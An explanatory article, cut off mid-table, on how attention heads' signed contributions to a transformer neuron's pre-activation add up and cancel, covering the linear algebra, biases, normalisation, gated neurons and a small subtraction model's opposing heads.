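# How attention heads add up and cancel in the input to a transformer neuron

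## What is a neuron's pre-activation, and why can heads be given shares of it?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models, including ChatGPT and Claude. It contains many small units called neurons. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a weight learned in training, and adds up the products plus a constant called the bias. This total is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron then applies a simple activation function to it, and the result determines how strongly the neuron affects the rest of the network.

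A neuron's input is a list of numbers formed by adding together the outputs of other components of the transformer. These include the attention heads, which carry information over from earlier parts of the text. The pre-activation is a weighted sum of the numbers in this list, so a researcher can apply the same weights to each head's output separately and calculate exactly how much that head contributed. Some contributions are positive and others are negative, so they can partly or wholly cancel. Researchers use this split in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs.

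### Tokens, embeddings and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. During training, the model learns an embedding for each token in the vocabulary, which is a vector (a list of numbers). *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, using embeddings of 512 numbers.

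The model keeps one vector of this length for every position in the text. It starts as the embedding of the token at that position (many models also add a vector that marks the position itself), and each layer then adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, express the residual stream at any layer as the embedding plus the outputs of all the components that have added to it so far. Since layers only add, a component can remove what an earlier one put there only by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this.

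### Attention heads

Layers come in pairs, an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Models usually have 12 to 96 or more pairs (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). Only the attention layers move information between positions. Each attention layer contains several heads (eight in the 2017 model), which run in parallel on the same input.

At a given position, a head computes a score for that position and every earlier one. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total of the results, which gives one attention weight per position. The weights are never negative and sum to one. The head also multiplies the residual stream at each of these positions by a learned matrix, W_V, to get a value vector, and averages the value vectors using the attention weights. For example, if there are two positions with one-number value vectors of 1 and −1, and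 their attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the average is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5. The head then multiplies the average by a second learned matrix, W_O, to get a vector as long as the residual stream, and adds this vector to the stream.

Because attention weights cannot be negative, a head can reduce a token's influence almost to zero but cannot reverse it. Whether a token raises or lowers a later quantity depends on its vector and on the head's two matrices, which are the same at every position. This makes it harder for a neuron to compute a difference, where one number must count positively and another negatively. Two heads with opposed matrices are one natural way to solve this.

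### The MLP layer and its neurons

The MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron", also known as the feedforward layer) works on each position separately. Vaswani and colleagues define it as

max(0, xW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2

where x is the layer's input at that position, a vector as long as the residual stream. Each column of the first matrix, which many researchers now write as W_in, holds the input weights of one neuron. The neuron multiplies the first number in x by its first weight, the second number by its second weight and so on, adds the products, and adds its own entry from b_1. So xW_1 + b_1 is the list of all the pre-activations in the layer. The 2017 model had 2,048 neurons in each MLP layer, every one of them with 512 input weights and a bias.

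The function max(0, ·) is the activation function ReLU. It leaves a positive pre-activation unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so the sign of the pre-activation determines whether the neuron is on or off. Many later models, such as GPT-2, use a smoother curve, GELU, which multiplies the pre-activation by the probability that a standard normal random variable falls below it. GELU turns 1.5 into about 1.40, and −1.5 into about −0.10 rather than zero. The second matrix then converts the neurons' outputs into a vector, which the layer adds to the residual stream.

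Some newer models, including Llama 3, have gated MLP layers such as SwiGLU. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums, applies an activation function to one, and multiplies the result by the other. The split works for each sum separately.

### Why a weighted sum comes apart

Mathematicians use the term linear form for a function that turns a vector into a number by a weighted sum:

f(v) = w_1v_1 + w_2v_2 + … + w_dv_d

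When a linear form acts on the sum of two vectors, the result equals the sum of its values on each vector alone:

f(u + v) = f(u) + f(v)

In every coordinate, w(u + v) = wu + wv. Adding up the coordinates and grouping the terms with u and the terms with v gives f(u + v) = f(u) + f(v). This equation is exact and holds for any number of vectors. The part that belongs to u is f(u), whatever v is.

A neuron's weighted sum is linear in the residual stream, which is a sum of vectors. The pre-activation is therefore a sum of signed numbers, one for each vector, and the number from a head's vector is that head's contribution to the neuron. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) calls this "the contribution of head h to the pre-activation".

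The bias makes the pre-activation an affine function, meaning a linear form plus a constant. Affine functions do not obey the rule above, because applying one to three vectors and adding the results counts the constant three times. We therefore split only the weighted sum and count the bias once, as a separate term that belongs to no head.

### Joined heads and added heads

All of this assumes that each head adds its own vector to the residual stream. The usual definition of attention does not look like that. Vaswani and colleagues lay the averages from all the heads end to end in one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix:

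Concat(head_1, …, head_h)W_O

In this form the output looks like a joint product of the whole layer, with no obvious part that belongs to a single head.

Elhage and colleagues showed that the two descriptions are the same calculation. Cut the large matrix into blocks of rows, one block for each head. When the long vector meets the matrix, the numbers from the first head multiply only the first block, the numbers from the second head multiply only the second block, and so on down. Writing r_1, r_2, … for the heads' averages, this gives

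[r_1, r_2, …]W_O = r_1W_O^1 + r_2W_O^2 + …

where W_O^1 is the first head's block, W_O^2 the second head's, and so on. (Their paper treats vectors as columns, so its matrices stand in the opposite order.) Take two heads, A and B, whose averages are the single numbers 0.5 and 2, and let the output matrix have the rows (6, 2) and (−0.5, 0.5). The joined vector (0.5, 2) times the matrix is (3 − 1, 1 + 1) = (2, 2). Separately, head A gives 0.5 × (6, 2) = (3, 1) and head B gives 2 × (−0.5, 0.5) = (−1, 1), which again add up to (2, 2). Programmers prefer the joined form because one large multiplication runs faster than many small ones.

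The idea of giving each head its own share of a neuron's input comes from the 2021 paper. Most of it concerns small transformers without MLP layers, which Elhage and colleagues had found much harder to understand than attention. In an appendix, however, they expand the pre-activations of a one-layer transformer with an MLP layer into a term for the token at the current position plus one term for each head. The first term measures how strongly each token directly encourages or inhibits a neuron, and a head's term measures how strongly the tokens it attends to do so through that head. They leave out biases and normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each layer in real models and has to be included in the full formula.

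They did not claim the algebra as new. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, had already written attention as a sum over heads and noted in a footnote that this is equivalent to the joined form. They used the sum to switch heads off by multiplying single terms by zero. In a translation model, removing one head at a time made a statistically significant difference for only 8 of the 96 heads in the encoder's self-attention layers, and in half of those cases the translations scored better without the head. The 2021 paper added a way to use the sum for reverse engineering, by multiplying out the weights along each path from a token, through a head, to a neuron.

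The identity holds for current models too. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, use it to remove heads from models in the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, where setting one head's term to zero leaves the other terms in that layer's sum untouched. (By "neuron" they mean one number in a head's output, which is a different thing from a neuron in an MLP layer.)

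### A neuron with two heads

Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and a neuron has input weights (1, −2) and bias 0.5. There is no normalisation. The embedding of the current token is (3, 0). Of the two heads above, head A adds (3, 1) and head B adds (−1, 1).

| Source | Vector in the residual stream | Weighted sum | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (3, 1) | 1 × 3 − 2 × 1 | 1 |
| Head B | (−1, 1) | 1 × (−1) − 2 × 1 | −3 |
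| Token embedding | (3, 0) | 1 × 3 − 2 × 0 | 3 |
| Bias | none | none | 0.5 |
| Pre-activation | (5, 2) | 1 × 5 − 2 × 2, plus 0.5 | 1.5 |

The last row shows the model's actual calculation. It adds the three vectors to get (5, 2), takes the weighted sum to get 1, and adds the bias of 0.5 to get 1.5. The shares add up to the same total, since 1 − 3 + 3 + 0.5 = 1.5.

Heads A and B contribute 1 and −3, which have opposite signs. Their net contribution, the sum with signs, is −2, and their gross contribution, the sum of the absolute values, is 4. The net is smaller in size than the gross because head A's 1 cancels part of head B's −3.

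Whether two heads oppose each other depends on the neuron. The two heads here cancel at this neuron, but their outputs are not opposites in the residual stream, since both add 1 to the second coordinate. A different neuron, with input weights (0, 1), would receive 1 from each head. Heads can even add to entirely separate coordinates and still cancel at a neuron whose weights combine those coordinates.

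The split also stops at the activation function, so the neuron's output can't be divided among the heads in the same way. ReLU turns the pre-activation of 1.5 into an output of 1.5. Applying ReLU to each of the four shares before adding them would give 1 + 0 + 3 + 0.5 = 4.5, because ReLU sets head B's −3 to 0 before it can cancel anything. Elhage and colleagues make the same point about GELU, which prevents them from carrying the expansion through an MLP layer as they do through attention.

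### What a researcher can learn from the shares

The most direct use of the split is finding which heads drive a given neuron. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, did this in GPT-2 and Pythia models for neurons whose output strongly favours one next token. They ran 10,000 pieces of text through each model and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most. They then used these 20 texts to score every head in the same or an earlier layer by the share in the table above, which is the sum of the head's output weighted by the neuron's input weights. One head in GPT-2 pushed up the neuron for "as" in phrases such as "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as" or "so long as". The neuron for "number" had one head that activated it for rankings ("number one") and another for identification numbers ("passport number").

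The shares also show whether the heads' contributions have the same sign, which is easy to miss when searching only for what activates a neuron. Neo and colleagues counted a head as active only if its score was more than two standard deviations above the average, so a strongly negative head could never count. In the two-head example, head B's contribution of −3 is the larger in magnitude, but a search for positive scores alone would have reported head A.

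## How is each head's share calculated, and when is the sum exact?

Multiplying a head's output by a neuron's input weights gives that head's share as one number. Since the output is an average over tokens, the share splits into one signed number for each token the head attends to. Applying the same algebra to the weights alone gives a table of how strongly each vocabulary token would push each neuron up or down through that head.

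### From the neuron back to the token

Write each vector in the residual stream as a row, and the neuron's input weights as a column w, which is one column of W_in. Leave biases and normalisation aside for now. At the neuron's position, a head gives attention weight a_1 to position 1, a_2 to position 2 and so on. The attention layer reads the vectors x_1, x_2, … at those positions. The head's share is

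(a_1 x_1 W_V + a_2 x_2 W_V + …) W_O w

It helps to multiply from the right, starting at the neuron:

1. The column w has one weight for each number in the residual stream.
2. W_O w has one entry for each number in the head's value vectors. It gives the neuron's sensitivity to each of those numbers.
3. W_V W_O w has one entry for each number in the residual stream at the attended position. These are the weights with which the neuron reads that position through this head.
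4. x_j W_V W_O w is a single number, the amount position j would add to the neuron if the head attended to nothing else. Multiplying it by a_j gives the amount position j actually adds.

So the share is a sum with one term per position:

a_1 x_1 W_V W_O w + a_2 x_2 W_V W_O w + …

In the earlier example, head A averaged the values 1 and −1 with attention weights 0.75 and 0.25 to get 0.5. Its W_O is the row (6, 2) and the neuron's weights w are (1, −2), so W_O w is 6 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = 2. A W_V with entries −1/3 and 1 gives the same values as before if position 1 holds the vector (0, 1) and position 2, the current token, holds (3, 0). W_V W_O w is then (−2/3, 2), so with an attention weight of 1, position 1 would add 2 to the neuron's input and position 2 would add −2. With the actual attention weights, they add 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 and 0.25 × (−2) = −0.5, so head A's share is 1.

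Terms of opposite sign can therefore cancel inside a single head as well as between heads. In this example, the current token adds 3 to the neuron's input directly and −0.5 through head A. A researcher can group the same terms by head or by token, depending on the question.

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, measured the size of a head's output before W_O because a layer sums its heads' vectors before the total reaches the residual stream, so W_O can make two heads cancel completely. Measuring after W_O made little difference to how many heads they could remove from three models without losing more than 1% accuracy (8.3% on average, compared with 8.6% when they measured before W_O). A head's share of a neuron's pre-activation has to be measured after W_O, because the neuron's input comes from the residual stream,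 where W_O has already been applied.

### The head-to-neuron matrix

In the first layer, the vector at each position is the embedding of its token, plus a position vector in some models. The embeddings are the rows of a matrix W_E. Multiplying all the embeddings and all the neurons' weights at once gives the head-to-neuron matrix:

W_E W_V W_O W_in

The matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each neuron. Each entry is how much the token adds to the neuron's pre-activation if the head attends fully to that token. Elhage and colleagues write the same product in the reverse order.

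Sorting the tokens by their entries in a neuron's column puts those that push the neuron up through this head at the top and those that push it down at the bottom. In the example, head A's column has 2 for the first token and −2 for the second. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* gives a real case from GPT-2 Small. The paper's list for one first-layer neuron combines six heads that spread their attention widely, and adjusts each token's entry for how much attention that token tends to receive. "UK", "favour", "centre" and "defence" are near the top, while "favor", "color", "center" and "defense" are near the bottom, so the neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.

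Attention weights sum to one, so a head's share (leaving out position vectors and biases) is a weighted average of the entries for the tokens in the text, and it falls between the smallest and largest of them. Adding 5 to every entry in a column would therefore raise the head's share by exactly 5 on every text, just as a larger bias would. If all the entries in a column lie between 5 and 6, the head raises the neuron's input on every text, by an amount that varies little with the tokens. The differences between entries are therefore often more informative than their signs.

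GPT-2 Small has 50,257 tokens and 3,072 neurons per MLP layer, so each head's matrix has about 154 million entries. Its rank is at most 64 because everything passes through the head's value vectors, which have only 64 numbers each. Every column is therefore a weighted sum of the same 64 columns. Elhage and colleagues advise keeping such products as separate factors and multiplying out only the parts needed.

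The matrix doesn't include where the head attends. Attention weights come from two other learned matrices, W_Q and W_K, which score pairs of positions, and from the softmax over the whole text, so computing them requires a forward pass on an actual text. A modest entry can matter a great deal if the head constantly attends to that token, while even an entry of 100 adds nothing at a weight of zero.

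This limit applies to any method that uses weights alone. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) scored all 630 million pairs of components in GPT-2 Small where one could write to the residual stream and the other could read from it, including every head paired with every later neuron. The map shows "the channels the weights permit", but not what the components send through them on a given text. Such maps can still find real structure. Switching off one group of heads that the map had picked out removed 94.7% of a model's ability to copy from earlier text. But unlike the head-to-neuron matrix, Wang's score has no sign. It runs from 0 to 1, so it can't show whether a head excites or inhibits a neuron.

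### The other terms and the biases

Heads in the same layer supply only some of a neuron's input. Before normalisation, the input also includes the current token's embedding e, its position vector p, and the output m of each component in an earlier layer.

| Source | Term | Changes with the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | e w | Only with the current token |
| Current position | p w | Only with the position |
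| Each component in earlier layers | m w | Yes |
| Each head, for each position j | a_j x_j W_V W_O w | Yes |
| Each head's value bias b_V | b_V W_O w | No |
| Attention layer's output bias b_O | b_O w | No |
| Neuron's own bias | b | No |

Some models lack position vectors or some of the biases. Elhage and colleagues note that one could treat the first two rows as an extra head that always attends to the current position and copies it unchanged. They kept these terms separate because they behave differently from real heads.

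In deeper layers, there can be very many rows for earlier components. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) splits each earlier MLP layer into its individual neurons, and a neuron's term is its activation multiplied by the dot product of its output weights and w. In these layers, the vectors x_j that the heads read are also sums, so researchers can trace each term back further, as a later section explains.

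Some models run the attention layer and the MLP layer in parallel instead of in sequence. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) gives one formula for both designs. In the parallel design, both layers read the same state, so an MLP neuron's head terms come only from earlier layers.

In GPT-2, each head adds a bias b_V to every value vector before averaging. Since the attention weights sum to one, the average always contains exactly one copy of b_V, wherever the head attends. The resulting term, b_V W_O w, is constant. Because b_V passes through that head's own matrix, it is natural to count this term as part of the head's share, but a researcher could equally move it into the neuron's bias.

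The output bias b_O doesn't belong to any one head, because the layer adds it once, after summing the heads. In *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, a study of image models, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) split the bias equally among the heads and stated this as an assumption. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies* instead lists bias terms as separate sources. Both methods give the correct total, but a head's share can be positive under one and negative under the other. Suppose a layer has 12 heads and b_O w is −1.2. Equal splitting gives each head −0.1 of the bias, so a head whose own output adds 0.05 to the neuron ends up with a share of −0.05. The choice of method also changes the gross contribution, and therefore the amount of cancellation a researcher would report.

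Keeping b_O separate seems better for studying cancellation. Setting a head's output to zero leaves b_O in place, so a share without b_O matches what zeroing the head removes. The choice doesn't matter when comparing one head's share on two texts (leaving normalisation aside), because the constant drops out of the difference.

### Folding in normalisation

In most current language models, each layer reads a normalised copy of the residual stream and adds its output to the original. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, give the formula for LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2:

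LN(x) = (x − μ)/s ⊙ γ + β

Here μ is the mean of the numbers in x and s is their standard deviation. The gain γ and the bias β are learned vectors, and ⊙ means multiplying number by number. RMSNorm, which Llama uses, does not subtract the mean, so s becomes the root mean square of the numbers. (Both add a tiny constant inside the square root to avoid dividing by zero.)

Everything except the division by s can move into the neuron's weights and bias without changing the result. Each new input weight is the original weight times the matching number in the gain γ. The new bias is the original bias plus the sum of β's entries, each multiplied by the matching original input weight.

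Subtracting the stream's mean from the stream gives the same weighted sum as subtracting the weights' mean from the weights. The weights (1, −2) have a mean of −0.5, so the centred weights are (1.5, −1.5). The stream (5, 2) has a mean of 3.5, so the centred stream is also (1.5, −1.5). The centred stream with the original weights gives 1.5 + 3 = 4.5, and the original stream with the centred weights gives 7.5 − 3 = 4.5. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies* uses a third method, which is to centre every component's output vector. All three methods give each head the same share.

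Let w and b now stand for the weights and bias after these steps. The full formula for a neuron's pre-activation is

z = (1/s)(e w + p w + Σ m w + Σ a_j x_j W_V W_O w + Σ b_V W_O w + b_O w) + b

The first sum runs over the components in earlier layers, the second over every head and every position, and the third over the heads. Here s is the normalisation scale at the neuron's position. The same s divides every term in the brackets, but not b.

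Attention layers normalise their input too, so x_j in this formula is the normalised vector at position j. In a first layer without position vectors, each token always has the same scale, so Elhage and colleagues normalise the whole embedding matrix once and can then ignore this step. GPT-2 adds position vectors, so the scale depends on both the token and its position, and one head-to-neuron matrix cannot give the exact entry for every position.

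Dividing by s leaves the pattern of cancellation among heads unchanged. No share changes sign, because s is positive, and the ratios between shares stay the same, because s is the same for every head at the position. Dividing by s does change the size of the shares relative to b. If the terms in the brackets add up to −1 and b is 0.5, the pre-activation is −0.5 when s is 1 and 0.25 when s is 4, so a ReLU neuron would be off in the first case and on in the second.

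If the example has an RMSNorm before the MLP layer, with every gain equal to 1, it divides the stream (5, 2) by a scale of √((25 + 4)/2) ≈ 3.81.

| Source | Before normalisation | After dividing by 3.81 |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 1 | 0.26 |
| Head B | −3 | −0.79 |
| Token embedding | 3 | 0.79 |
| Neuron's bias | 0.5 | 0.5 (not divided) |
| Pre-activation | 1.5 | 0.76 |

### Predicting what happens after a change

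For one recorded forward pass, the sum is exact apart from rounding error, because it uses the attention weights and scales that the model computed in that pass. Predictions about a changed forward pass are generally approximate, since the change may alter those weights and scales.

Suppose a researcher wants to know what the neuron would receive without head B. Head B's share is −0.79, so subtracting it from 0.76 gives a prediction of 1.55. This treats the scale as frozen at 3.81. But without head B the stream is (6, 1), and its root mean square is 4.30. The weighted sum is 6 − 2 = 4, so the actual pre-activation is 4/4.30 + 0.5 = 1.43. The prediction is right that the pre-activation increases, but it is 0.12 too high.

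To find the error in the frozen prediction, let R be everything in the brackets except the head's own term, and let s′ be the scale after removing the head. The frozen prediction is R/s + b and the true value is R/s′ + b, so the error is R(1/s − 1/s′), which depends on what else reaches the neuron. Removing head A leaves the stream at (2, 1), which has a weighted sum of 0, so the frozen prediction of 0.5 is exactly right. A head with a share of zero can still affect the neuron by changing the scale. For example, a third head that added (2, 1) to the original stream would have a share of 2 − 2 = 0, but it would raise the scale from 3.81 to 5.39 and lower the pre-activation from 0.76 to 0.69.

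*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) splits such changes into two factors, one for the sum and one for the scale. It does this for the output of a two-layer model, but the method also works for neurons. When head B disappears, the sum in the brackets grows from 1 to 4, a factor of 4. The rise in the scale contributes a factor of 3.81/4.30, or about 0.89. The neuron's input, excluding its bias, therefore grows by a factor of about 3.5.

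Attention weights may also change. Removing a head does not affect the other heads in its layer, so in a one-layer model the scale is the only source of error when predicting a pre-activation without one head. But changing a token in the text gives the new token a new score, and the softmax then redistributes attention over all the positions. In deeper models, removing an early head also changes the input to later heads, which changes their attention weights and value vectors.

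Treating the recorded weights as constants is known as frozen attention. *DifFRACT* (2026) combines it with frozen normalisation scales in an image-generating transformer. The attention output then becomes an affine function of the value vectors, and it matches the original to floating-point precision, but only on the recorded input.

If a fraction t of a head's attention moves from some tokens to others, the head's share changes by at most t times the gap between the largest and smallest amounts a token would add if it received all the attention, divided by s. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* uses this bound to justify an approximate attention pattern for six heads in GPT-2 Small, where t was typically about 0.05. For head A, where the two amounts are 2 and −2, moving 5% of the attention would change the share by at most 0.2 before normalisation.

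### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

*You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) showed that a trained language model can do without the varying scale. Until then, the only available language models without LayerNorm were tiny. Baroni, Heimersheim and colleagues extended this result to all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced s with a fixed average, one normalisation step at a time, and trained the model a little further after each replacement to let it adapt. This took 300 training steps for the smallest model and 800 for the largest. On text filtered to resemble the training data, the models' prediction loss was 0.03 to 0.1 higher than that of the best comparison model.

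They then tested direct logit attribution, which applies the calculation in this section to the model's final output. It divides a head's output by the recorded scale and multiplies the result by the output weights for a chosen next token. They compared this with the true direct effect, which they found by subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and recomputing the scale. The test covered every head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens.

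| Model | Average error, as a share of the average true effect |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% |
| GPT-2 Small, trained further with LayerNorm | 58% |
| GPT-2 Small, trained further without LayerNorm | 0% |

An error as large as 49% may arise because, in the formula above, a small change in the scale affects the whole remaining sum. If that sum is much larger than one head's contribution, the error can be about as large as the contribution. These figures are for next-token scores, and the paper does not give similar figures for the pre-activations of MLP neurons. The algebra is the same for neurons, but the size of the error may differ.

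Removing LayerNorm did not improve every method. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of copying an activation from one prompt into another. It was no more accurate in the models without LayerNorm, even though many researchers had blamed LayerNorm for its errors. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the errors probably come from the model's other nonlinear steps.

Some components affect the output by changing the LayerNorm scale. For example, GPT-2 Medium's last MLP layer has a few "confidence neurons" that affect all next-token scores about equally. Replacing the activations of three of these neurons with their averages made the original model's predictions worse but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm. A list of shares calculated with a frozen scale would miss this kind of influence. The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident, so although they are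 useful for testing methods, they are not exact copies of the originals.

The scale matters less in some experiments. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studies heads in GPT-2 Small that become more important after a researcher removes others that serve the same function. When every normalisation scale was frozen at its original value, the known backup heads kept 81% of this increase in importance, so most of it did not depend on rescaling. Freezing the scale shows how much of a measured effect passes through normalisation.

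### Models that normalise in other places

The formula assumes that heads add their vectors directly to the residual stream. As Basile and colleagues explain, this holds for designs that normalise before each layer. The original 2017 transformer normalised after each addition, so the division in the normalisation step changed the stream itself. A neuron's input is still an exact sum in that design, but terms from earlier layers have been divided several times before they reach the neuron.

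Some models, such as Gemma 2, also normalise the attention layer's output before adding it to the stream. This step divides each head's vector and b_O by a second scale, which depends on their sum. The split remains exact for that forward pass if a researcher folds the step's gain into W_O and records the second scale. But what each head adds to the stream now depends on the other heads. In the example, heads A and B produce (3, 1) and (−1, 1), which add up to (2, 2) and have a root mean square of 2. Head A's part of the normalised output is therefore (1.5, 0.5). Without head B, the root mean square is 2.24 and head A's part shrinks to (1.34, 0.45), even though head A still produces (3, 1).

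The effect is much stronger when heads nearly cancel. Suppose two heads produce (10, 0) and (−9, 1). Their sum is (1, 1), which has a root mean square of 1, so normalisation leaves both vectors unchanged. Removing the second head raises the root mean square to 7.07 and cuts the first head's output from (10, 0) to (1.41, 0). A prediction that froze the scale would be about seven times too large. In such a model, cancellation between heads also doesn't make the layer's total output small, because normalisation scales up whatever remains.

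### Gated neurons

For the gated neurons in models such as Llama and OLMo, Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write the activation as

Swish(x_gate) × x_in

where x_gate and x_in are the neuron's two weighted sums of the normalised stream, and Swish(x) = x/(1 + e^−x) is a smooth relative of ReLU. Gemma uses GELU in place of Swish. Since each sum has its own split, each head has two shares in a gated neuron, and these can have different signs.

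Suppose a gated neuron has gate weights (1, −2), input weights (0, 1) and no biases. The stream from the example gives the following shares.

| Source | Gate | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 1 | 1 |
| Head B | −3 | 1 |
| Token embedding | 3 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 2 |
| Sum divided by 3.81 | 0.26 | 0.53 |

Heads A and B contribute with opposite signs to the gate but with the same sign to the input. Swish turns the gate value of 0.26 into 0.15, and multiplying by the input value of 0.53 gives an activation of about 0.08.

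The two splits are exact, but their product does not split by head. Even without Swish, multiplying the two sums would produce cross terms, such as head A's share of the gate times head B's share of the input, and these belong to both heads. The sign of an activation also depends on both sums. If x_gate is positive, a negative x_in makes the activation negative, so the neuron subtracts its output vector from the stream instead of adding it. (Some of these signs are conventions, as a later section explains.)

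Removing head B and recomputing the scale as 4.30 raises the gate sum from 0.26 to 0.93 and lowers the input sum from 0.53 to 0.23. The activation roughly doubles, from 0.08 to 0.16, even though head B had been adding to the input.

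## How does a small transformer use opposing heads to tell whether a − b is negative?

A small transformer trained on subtraction shows how opposing heads can let a neuron compare two numbers. A researcher described the model in two posts from late 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where people often publish informal AI safety research. The first post explains how the model predicts whether a − b is positive or negative, and its sequel, *2 digit subtraction*, explains how the model finds the number that follows the sign.

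Two of the model's heads mainly carry b to the position where the model answers, and the other two mainly carry a. In many neurons, a larger b raises the input and a larger a lowers it, so the neuron switches on when b is larger than a. These neurons lower the score of "+" and raise the score of "−".

### The task and the model

Each problem looks like 46 − 16 =, where both numbers are from 0 to 99 and every number is a single token. The model must output the sign and then the size of the answer, here + and then 30. Zero counts as positive, so the sign is + in 5,050 of the 10,000 possible problems and − in the other 4,950.

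The model has one attention layer with four heads, numbered 0 to 3, followed by one MLP layer with 512 ReLU neurons. It predicts the sign at the position of the "=" token and gets 98.5% of signs right.

This design makes the split into head contributions unusually easy to use. The model always predicts the sign at the fourth position, where the current token is always "=", so the terms for the current token, the position and the biases are the same in every problem. The researcher's formula for the model also has no normalisation step, so there is no varying scale to account for. If a neuron's input differs between 46 − 16 and 16 − 46, the whole difference must come through the four heads.

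Almost all of the sign decision also passes through the neurons. The attention layer's output and the token embeddings can affect the final scores directly, bypassing the MLP layer, but the researcher found these direct effects negligible.

### Where the heads attend

At the "=" position, the heads typically divide their attention as follows.

| Head | Attention to a | Attention to b | Attention to the minus sign and "=" |
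|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Head 1 always attends to b and head 2 always attends to a. Heads 0 and 3 form a looser pair, in which head 0 attends more to b and head 3 attends more to a by about the same amount.

Heads 0 and 3 split their remaining attention about evenly between the minus sign and "=". These two tokens appear in every problem, so attending to them adds a roughly constant amount to each neuron's input. The minus sign seems to matter very little, since deleting the information at its position made essentially no difference to the model's predictions.

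The figures for heads 0 and 3 are rounded typical values. Their actual weights vary because the softmax depends on the numbers in the problem. The pattern holds only at the "=" position. One position later, where the model predicts the number, the same four heads attend quite differently.

### Neuron 17

The researcher found two main patterns in how each neuron's pre-activation changes with a and b. Some pre-activations rise or fall steadily with a − b, others go up and down in waves as a and b increase, and many neurons mix the two. The waves probably help with the number rather than the sign, and a later section discusses them.

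Neuron 17 is the post's main example of the steady pattern. Its pre-activation is approximately

c_1(a − b) + c_2

with c_1 = −0.024 and c_2 = 0.126. For 46 − 16, a − b is 30, so the pre-activation is −0.024 × 30 + 0.126 = −0.594. ReLU replaces this with zero and the neuron is off. For 16 − 46, a − b is −30, the pre-activation is 0.72 + 0.126 = 0.846, and the neuron is on.

The same formula gives the neuron's response across the whole range.

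| Problem | a − b | Pre-activation | Output after ReLU | Correct sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 − 0 | 99 | −2.250 | 0 | + |
| 46 − 16 | 30 | −0.594 | 0 | + |
| 50 − 45 | 5 | 0.006 | 0.006 | + |
| 50 − 50 | 0 | 0.126 | 0.126 | + |
| 50 − 51 | −1 | 0.150 | 0.150 | − |
| 16 − 46 | −30 | 0.846 | 0.846 | − |
| 0 − 99 | −99 | 2.502 | 2.502 | − |

The pre-activation crosses zero at a − b = 0.126/0.024 = 5.25, and the neuron is on below that value. It is on for every negative answer, but also for the 585 problems whose answer is between 0 and 5, where the correct sign is +. Going from 50 − 50 to 50 − 51 makes the answer negative but raises the neuron's output by only 0.024, the same as any other step of one.

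Neuron 17 therefore can't determine the sign alone. It supplies a quantity that grows with the amount by which b exceeds a, and the model has to combine many such quantities and compare the total with a threshold.

The name "sign neuron" would not cover everything neuron 17 does. *2 digit subtraction* shows that when a and b are both small and close together, the neuron also raises the scores of small and large number tokens and lowers the scores of those in between. Raising the scores of large numbers looks like a mistake, because the answer in these cases is small.

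### How the heads push neuron 17 in opposite directions

The fitted line and the attention weights together imply that heads oppose each other at neuron 17. When a rises by 10 and b stays the same, the neuron's pre-activation falls by 0.24. Only the heads can bring a to the "=" position, and most of the attention to a comes from heads 2 and 3, so together they must push the pre-activation further down as a grows. Likewise, heads 0 and 1 must together push it further up as b grows. If a and b both rise by 10, the two effects cancel and the pre-activation stays the same.

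This argument depends on the attention weights staying roughly constant as the numbers change. It also does not show how much each of the two heads on each side contributes. For example, the entire effect of a could come from head 2, with head 3 contributing nothing or even pushing the other way.

To look at the heads separately, the researcher calculated each one's head-to-neuron matrix. The column for neuron 17 includes an entry for each number from 0 to 99. The researcher plotted the entries against the numbers and fitted a straight line for each head:

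entry for the number t ≈ mt + o

Here m is the slope and o is the intercept. With attention weights A_a on a and A_b on b, the head's share of the pre-activation is then approximately

A_a(ma + o) + A_b(mb + o)

The four shares add up to a multiple of b − a plus a constant, as the next section derives.

All four heads had a clear linear trend. Heads 0 and 1 had about the same slope, and heads 2 and 3 had the opposite slope. Since neuron 17 rises with b, the rising lines must belong to heads 0 and 1. The lines for heads 0 and 3 were almost exact opposites in both slope and intercept.

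| Head | Mainly reads | Line for neuron 17 | Variation explained by the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | b | Rising | 68% |
| 1 | b | Rising | 97% |
| 2 | a | Falling | 89% |
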